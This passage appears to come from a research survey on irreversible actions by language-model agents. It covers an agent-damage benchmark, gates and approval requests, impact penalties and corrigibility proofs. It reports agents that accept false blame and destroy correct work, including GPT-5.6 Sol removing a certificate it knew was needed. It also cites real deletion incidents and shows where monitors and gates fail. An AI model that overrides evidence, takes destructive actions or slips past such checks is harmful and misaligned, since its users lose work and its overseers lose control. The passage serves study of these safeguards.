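The gate never runs the undo sequence to check that it works, and an omission in the catalogue can let an irreversible action through. No one labelled the 1,745 blocked actions as harmful or harmless, so the experiments show how the gate affected task reward but not how much damage it prevented.

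### Agents that wreck correct work

Damage is easier to measure when the work starts out correct. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, studied agents that had finished a job correctly and were then blamed for a later fault. In each of their 365 tasks, files in the workspace support what the agent did, but the agent cannot see the evidence that would settle the accusation. The right response is to leave the work alone and ask for that evidence.

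In one task, an infrastructure lead blames a website's approved security certificate for an error. After the agent acts, a program simulates 60 secure connections to the site, which all fail if the agent has removed the certificate and all succeed if it has left it in place. GPT-5.6 Sol recognized that there was no replacement certificate and that secure connections would stop without one, but it still removed the certificate. This shows an agent foreseeing damage and going ahead more clearly than any of the five incidents does.

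Mao and colleagues tested 14 models in Claude Code. Claude Sonnet 5 damaged correct work in 12.5% of its runs, Claude Opus 5 in 19.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 48.2% and MiniMax-M2.7 in 60.1%. Weaker models tended to accept the blame and then "fix" the work. Stronger models did damage less often, but when they did, they had often already cited the evidence in favour of the work, as in more than half of Opus 5's damaging runs.

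The rate of damage also depended on the harness, the software that provides the model's tools and runs its commands. Grok 4.5 damaged work in 27% of runs in the Claude Code harness and 43% in OpenCode. Its use of the available evidence was about the same in both, so the difference probably comes from how readily it acted on the accusation.

Mao and colleagues then tried three remedies with GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3 in four harnesses. The first was a written rule that the agent must present new evidence, checkable in the workspace, before undoing or deleting verified work. The second was a gate that blocked such actions until the agent cited this evidence or the user confirmed a second time. The third was a version of the gate that activated only when the recent conversation showed signs of a false confession or ignored evidence.

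| Remedy | Runs with damage | Runs with a false confession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 39.4% |
| Written evidence rule | 13.2% | 17.3% |
| Gate on irreversible actions | 11.9% | 23.1% |
| Gate activated by warning signs | 10.8% | 18.5% |

With the ordinary gate, the agent still accepted the blame in nearly a quarter of runs, but it did damage in only about one in eight. A gate can therefore prevent much of the harm from a bad decision without correcting the decision. The ordinary gate did only slightly better than the written rule, which is somewhat surprising given that the agent in the Replit incident ignored a code freeze. Perhaps a rule that specifies what evidence to look for is easier to follow than one that forbids all changes, though the study did not compare the two.

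Every accusation in the study was false, so the results don't show how often the gates prevent agents from correcting real mistakes. A gate that blocked all changes would have prevented all the damage and got a perfect result. AgentAbstain's paired tasks avoided this problem, and Mao and colleagues suggested adding justified accusations to future tests.

### What undoing an action can destroy

Backups make many gates unnecessary, but restoring a backup can itself do damage. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a text file, sometimes had another writer change it afterwards, and then tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit. The first restored a saved copy of the whole file. The second did so only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third used a three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version to remove only the agent's edit.

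| Later change by someone else | Saved copy | Saved copy, if file untouched | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | restores the file | restores the file | restores the file |
| In another paragraph | erases the later work | does nothing | removes only the agent's edit |
| On the same line | erases the later work | does nothing | does nothing |

Each result was the same for all four versions of the test file. In the two cases marked "erases the later work", the file matched the original exactly, so checking only whether the restoration had succeeded would not have revealed the loss.

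Restoring a saved copy fails in the same way as the starting-state baseline, which gave the gridworld agent a reason to take the sushi before a hungry person could eat it. Both methods treat the state before the agent acted as the state the world ought to be in. Waghmare and Sufi do not make this comparison. Let $s_0$ be the original file, $A$ the agent's edit and $B$ a colleague's later edit. The saved copy brings back $s_0$. If the agent had never acted, the file would now be $s_0 + B$, which corresponds to the inaction baseline. A three-way merge is meant to reconstruct $s_0 + B$.

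A merge can remove the agent's edit and keep the colleague's only when the two edits are independent. If the colleague rewrote a sentence that the agent had written, nobody knows what the colleague would have written without it. The colleague may also have referred in another paragraph to a figure that the agent added, in which case the merge would remove the figure but leave the reference. The gridworld designers could use a simulator to see what would have happened without the agent, but no such simulator exists for a shared folder.

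The comparison is limited because the gridworld agent interfered to lower its penalty, while a restore command has no goal. The command erases the colleague's work only because nobody designed it to check for later changes.

The same problem appeared in other tools. When someone else had added a row to a database table the agent had created, deleting the table to undo the agent's action also deleted the row. In Git, Waghmare and Sufi had a contributor save a change after the agent had saved one. The usual command for going back one change then removed the contributor's change from the current version of the project and left the agent's in place. In both cases, they could prevent the loss with a check that postponed the undo if anything had changed since the agent's action, but the agent's mistake then remains until a person deals with it.

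Even when nobody else is involved, the name of an action may not show whether someone can undo it. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into a web form, closed the browser tab and reopened it. Chromium and Firefox restored text in a plain box but Safari didn't, and none of the three restored text in a rich-text editor. Whether closing a tab is reversible therefore depends on the browser and on how the website stores drafts, and an agent may not know either of these.

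Disclosure is different because restoring a copy of the earlier state cannot make people forget what they have read. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put any deliberate delivery of information to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the message later. They do not apply this to notifications that a tool sends incidentally, such as an automatic email about a changed calendar entry. They admit that this boundary needs clearer guidance. It matters because many office tools notify someone whenever anything changes, and if every notification counted as disclosure, a gate would have to treat much routine work as irreversible.

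### Approvals that nobody reads

Run-time checks usually leave the decision on an irreversible action to a person, who may not give it much thought. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec advised against a scope so narrow that the user must approve trivial actions, since this "could habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". It gave no figures for how quickly this happens.

The experiments on gates and training do not measure how people would respond to approval requests. Waghmare and Sufi counted only how often their gate would request approval. Of 770 ordinary runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request. In EffectWorld, the simulated user confirms whatever the agent proposes. When two meetings had the same title and differed only in date, one trained model deleted the wrong meeting in 12 of 29 cases. It took almost no unconfirmed actions in that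 set of tasks, so the user must have approved nearly all of these deletions. A more attentive user might have noticed the wrong date if the agent mentioned it.

The figures from Waghmare and Sufi show how much attention a gate can afford to lose. They also tried a narrower gate that asked only before the most serious actions. It would have made 1,087 requests in ordinary runs instead of 1,904, but it would have held back only 9 of the 29 attack actions instead of all of them. Let $r_{\text{narrow}}$ and $r_{\text{wide}}$ be the fractions of requests that the user reads carefully, and suppose that a careful reader always spots an attack. The wider gate then stops more attacks only if

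$$29\, r_{\text{wide}} > 9\, r_{\text{narrow}}$$

so the user must read at least 31% as large a share of its requests. If the gate treats web visits as ordinary reading, it holds back 18 actions and the figure rises to 50%. A user who reads 90% of the narrower gate's requests would then have to read more than 45% of the wider gate's, although there are about 1.7 times as many.

These numbers come from deliberate attacks on one older model, so they may not apply to accidents. An accidental deletion can also be harder to spot than an attack that sends private data to an unknown address, because it can look like part of the job the user asked for, such as rebuilding a testing environment. In the Windows junctions incident, the developer would probably have approved the deletion, because neither the developer nor the agent knew that the folders led to the live project.

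A delay can protect people even if they read nothing beforehand. Railway, for example, now allows 48 hours to reverse a deletion made by software, so a customer who discovers a mistake the next morning can recover the data, whatever they or their agent approved the day before. Delaying an email gives the same protection, but only until the email is sent.

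## Impact penalties applied to language-model agents (2025–2026)

Researchers have rarely applied relative reachability or attainable utility preservation (AUP) to language models. Kovalenko and Redchych cite relative reachability as background and observe that research on language-model agents has mostly dealt with irreversible actions in evaluations. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) mentions the side-effects literature only to distinguish that literature's baselines from a reference value for judging performance.

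The main exception is *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), which adapts AUP's penalty to agents that choose among a few candidate actions.

### Scores from weaker models

AUP measures impact by changes in Q-values, which an agent has to learn for every auxiliary goal. Overman and Bayati replaced the Q-values with scores from "overseers", which can be smaller language models or any other program that returns a number. The main agent gives each candidate action $a$ in situation $s$ a usefulness score, $U(s,a)$. One candidate must be a cautious default, $a_0$, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. Each of the $N$ overseers then gives every candidate a score, $q_i(s,a)$, and the penalty is

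$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0) \right|$$

The agent takes the action with the highest $U(s,a) - \lambda\,\Delta(s,a)$, choosing the default in a tie. The method runs while the agent is working, so it does not require the agent to have learned to avoid impact in training.

The formula has no scaling term, because $\lambda$ adjusts itself after every action:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

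Here $\ell_t$ is the loss, from 0 for a harmless action to 1 for a harmful one, $\alpha$ is the average loss the designer will tolerate, and $\eta$ sets the size of each adjustment. The designer no longer has to guess how many points of reward to subtract for each unit of impact.

As an invented example, suppose an agent has to free disk space and two overseers rate its options from 0 to 10:

| Candidate | Usefulness | Overseers' scores | Penalty $\Delta$ |
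|---|---|---|---|
| List the large files and ask (default) | 3 | 9 and 9 | 0 |
| Clear the cache | 6 | 8 and 9 | 1 |
| Delete the old backups | 9 | 2 and 4 | 12 |

The agent deletes the backups if $\lambda$ is below about 0.273, clears the cache if it is between that and 3, and asks if it is 3 or more. If $\lambda$ starts at 0.20, deleting the backups scores $9 - 2.4 = 6.6$ and clearing the cache scores 5.8, so the agent deletes the backups. The loss is 1, and with $\eta$ and $\alpha$ both 0.1, $\lambda$ rises to $0.20 + 0.1(1 - 0.1) = 0.29$. When the same choice comes up again, clearing the cache scores 5.71 and deleting the backups scores 5.52, so the agent clears the cache. The loss is now 0, and $\lambda$ falls to $0.29 + 0.1(0 - 0.1) = 0.28$.

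One more harmless action brings $\lambda$ down to 0.27, and the agent deletes backups again. If the agent kept facing this choice, it would settle into a cycle of one deletion and nine harmless actions, which is the 10% that the designer allowed.

### What the guarantee requires

Let $\bar\lambda$ be a level of $\lambda$ at which the agent takes the default in every situation. Overman and Bayati prove a limit on $T_n$, the total loss over the first $n$ actions:

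$$T_n \le \alpha n + \frac{\bar\lambda - \lambda_0}{\eta} + 1$$

The proof works because $\lambda$ tracks how far the losses have exceeded the allowance. It cannot rise much above $\bar\lambda$, since at that level the agent takes only the default, which causes no loss. The total excess therefore has a fixed limit, and the excess per action shrinks as the agent takes more actions. In the disk example, $\bar\lambda$ is 3 and the limit is 29 harmful actions beyond the allowance, so the theorem guarantees a rate of at most 39% after 100 actions and 12.9% after 1,000.

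The guarantee holds even if an adversary picks the situations. But it assumes that the default never causes a loss, that there are finitely many situations and actions, and that the controller observes each loss exactly and immediately. The starting value $\lambda_0$ must also be at most $\eta$ above $\bar\lambda$.

A further assumption is that at least one overseer scores every other candidate differently from the default. If all of them give a harmful action the same scores as the default, its penalty is zero and no value of $\lambda$ will deter the agent. If the scores differ only slightly, deterring the agent requires a very large $\lambda$, which may also make it give up most useful actions. This could easily have happened with the Windows junctions, because an overseer that misidentified them as ordinary folders would not have scored deleting them as harmful.

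### The experiments

Overman and Bayati tested the method on two games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text games labeled for ethical violations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how useful each choice was. Five overseers, all running the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, rated the choices for different concerns, such as honesty or harm to others. The games have no option to do nothing, so the default was whichever choice had the fewest violations by Sonnet's count. Only violations beyond that minimum counted as a loss.

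The table gives averages over 10 runs of 100 steps for each game.

| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |

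At the 10% target, violations in *Hero of Kendrickstone* fell from 21.5% to 10.9%, while reward fell from 54.0 to 49.0. Rewards varied by 7 or 8 points between runs, so the drop in reward may be partly due to chance. In *Pendragon Rising*, the same target reduced reward more, by nearly a quarter. In a separate software-engineering test, weaker models also kept a stronger agent's rate of harmful changes close to the target, though the agent solved fewer tasks.

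The problem was easier in the games than it would be in ordinary use. Sonnet's counts determined both the default and the loss, so the agent always had an option that was harmless by definition. A company whose agent works on a live database has no such count for each command. If it did, it could forbid the commands that do avoidable damage.

The experiments also depart from the original idea of AUP, keeping only its sum of absolute differences from a default. An overseer's rating for honesty reflects what a language model has learned about human values, which early researchers had hoped an impact measure would not need. The rating also measures the overseer's opinion of an action rather than how well the agent could pursue other goals afterwards.

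A gridworld experiment was closer to the original because it used Q-values, with one set for each of eight animal species that the agent should avoid harming. Animals were plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. The self-adjusting penalty earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for AUP with a fixed $\lambda$, with nearly the same share of harmful steps (22.9% against 22.5%). In two shorter comparisons, it did less harm than AUP in summer (61 against 88) but more in winter (55 against 19), and slightly more in total (116 against 107). Overman and Bayati considered the winter result the right trade-off because the agent explored more while the risk was low. Each harmful step counted as one loss regardless of how many animals it harmed, so the controller limited how often the agent did harm but not how much harm it did each time.

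### Harm that happens only once

An average rate is a reasonable target for small, frequent harms, but not for the loss of a company's only database. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and recommend monitoring individual actions as well. $\lambda$ rises only after a loss, so in the disk example the controller cannot respond until the agent has deleted the backups.

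Starting with a higher $\lambda$ only postpones the deletion. If $\lambda$ starts at 3, the agent asks at first, but each harmless action lowers $\lambda$ by 0.01. After 273 harmless actions, $\lambda$ reaches 0.27 and the agent deletes the backups. Armstrong and Levinstein thought it unsafe for designers to lower a penalty's weight step by step. This controller lowers the weight automatically and raises it only when something goes wrong.

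With a target of zero, $\lambda$ would never fall, but it would still rise only after a loss. The designer would therefore still face the old problem of choosing $\lambda$, because its starting value would have to be high enough to prevent the first deletion and low enough for the agent to be useful.

The controller also needs feedback about the damage. If people notice only half of the harmful actions, at random, a 10% target permits a true rate of about 20%. A delay in noticing is less serious when the harm is small. If every loss is reported within $D$ actions, the theorem still holds but permits $D$ more excess losses. For an agent that acts once a minute, an eight-hour delay permits 480 more.

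Requiring a safe default raises the same problem as the car on the winding road. Doing nothing is usually safe for an agent that has not started, but an agent that has just emptied a database table to rebuild it may do harm by stopping.

Finally, the absolute difference penalizes actions that the overseers prefer to the default. If an overseer gives the default a 7, an action that scores 10 gets the same penalty as one that scores 4. An agent could therefore be penalized for making an extra backup. AUP penalized gains to discourage an agent from evading its off switch, but a higher score for honesty or safety carries no such risk.

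### Charging for risk in advance

A proposal based on insurance avoids some of these problems. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, would charge an agent a toll for each action with outside effects:

$$c(a) = \max\big(\rho(L_a) - \rho(L_{a_0}),\ 0\big)$$

$L_a$ is the uncertain loss if the agent takes action $a$, and $\rho$ converts that loss into a single measure of risk. A contract sets a default for each kind of action in advance, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email, or recording a proposed deletion instead of deleting a table. An action safer than the default receives no penalty.

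The agent starts with a risk budget. Before each action, a gate compares a deliberately high estimate of the action's toll with the remaining budget. If the estimate fits, the gate allows the action and deducts the estimate from the budget. Otherwise it blocks the action, substitutes the default or asks a person. Chen proves that if there is a probability of $1-\delta$ that no estimate is too low, the total toll stays within the budget with at least that probability. With a budget of 100, the gate never allows an action with an estimated toll of 500, so it can prevent the loss of a database without an earlier loss to learn from.

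The toll per broken vase can also increase as damage accumulates, whereas relative reachability penalizes each further vase less than the last. If the total toll for $k$ vases were $k^2$, the tenth vase would add 19 times as much as the first. Splitting a large deletion into many small ones would not reduce the total toll, as long as the same contract terms covered them all.

The approach depends on its estimates, which will be too low if the simulator that produces them misjudges an action. Chen's paper is theoretical and leaves the experiments to a companion paper.

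### An AUP term in a proof of corrigibility

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives such an agent five objectives, in decreasing order of weight: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing its task. The fourth is a version of AUP for an agent that cannot observe the world completely:

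$$U_4 = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \left| m_i^{\text{after}} - m_i^{\text{before}} \right|$$

There are $k$ auxiliary utilities, each between 0 and 1. The agent does not know the exact state of the world, so $m_i^{\text{before}}$ and $m_i^{\text{after}}$ are the values it expects the $i$-th utility to have, given its beliefs before and after it acts. The objective for the off switch has the same form, with a single utility for whether the switch works.

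Nayebi defines doing nothing as leaving the world exactly as it is, so the comparison is with the present state. In a world that changes by itself, the agent could therefore lose points for changes other people make, as it does with the starting-state baseline.

The weights prevent the task reward from outweighing the impact penalty. If the task reward lies between $-B$ and $B$ and the smallest possible nonzero penalty is $c$, the weight on impact must be more than $2B/c$ times the weight on the task. With $B = 1$ and $c = 0.01$, the ratio must exceed 200. Krakovna and colleagues' agent could break eggs to make a sufficiently valuable omelette, but under these weights no task reward is high enough to justify breaking them.

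Nayebi's first theorem concerns a single round in which the assistant can act at once, propose an action and wait for approval, or switch itself off. The best policy is always to propose and wait, tell the truth, leave the off switch alone and incur no AUP penalty. The assistant waits because deference is weighted heavily, not because of the AUP term. The proof assumes that some truthful message always brings the penalty to zero. This is doubtful for many real tasks, because an approved action can have side effects that no message would prevent, as when making an omelette requires breaking eggs.

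A second theorem covers several rounds and allows for errors in learning the five objectives. It limits the probability that the assistant ever acts without approval, lies or incurs an AUP penalty. But unless the designer also clips the rewards, the theorem's conditions require a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1/3 at best, whereas the SafeLife experiments used 0.97. The limit also includes the factor

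$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{-t}$$

which is about 73,000 for ten rounds with $\gamma = 0.3$. The learning errors would have to be tiny for the theorem to give any assurance about a long task.

The paper reports no experiments. For language models, Nayebi suggests calculating the AUP term from distances between a model's internal representations, but leaves agents that use tools for hours to future work.

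### Empowerment, training penalties and reachability

Recent work also uses empowerment, though not as a penalty. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimated from text records how much an agent's actions influenced what happened later. In one test, an agent had to find the login details for a shop's administration pages. Typing valid details scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones −0.094. (The estimate can be negative, although empowerment itself cannot.) A monitor using this estimate might therefore detect when an agent gains access to something important, as the PocketOS agent did with the token it found, without needing a list of every action that gives such access.

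The estimate can be misleading. Some small models scored highly because their invalid tool calls produced many different error messages. A written record of an agent's moves inflates its empowerment in a similar way.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding assistant trained to increase the programmer's empowerment instead of limiting its own. The assistant writes the predictable parts of a program and stops where the programmer probably has a decision to make. In an 18-person study, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time. The method does not measure damage to files or other people's work.

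Penalties during training have returned in a narrower form. *RLVP* (2026) describes rewarding an agent for its result while penalizing it for breaking rules that a program can check, such as a requirement to read a record before changing it. On one benchmark this reduced harmful actions about sixfold, although the small model tested rarely completed the tasks with or without the penalty. Someone has to write the rules, so the method does not protect against damage that nobody anticipated.

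"Reachability" now often has a different meaning from the one in relative reachability. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) uses the term as control engineers do, for predicting whether the text a model is generating will become unsafe, and adjusts the model's internal state if so. The undo score in Kang and colleagues' gate is probably closer to relative reachability than any other recent measure. However, a single irreversible step brings the undo score to zero, while relative reachability averages over all states, so losing a few important ones can barely change the result if thousands remain reachable.
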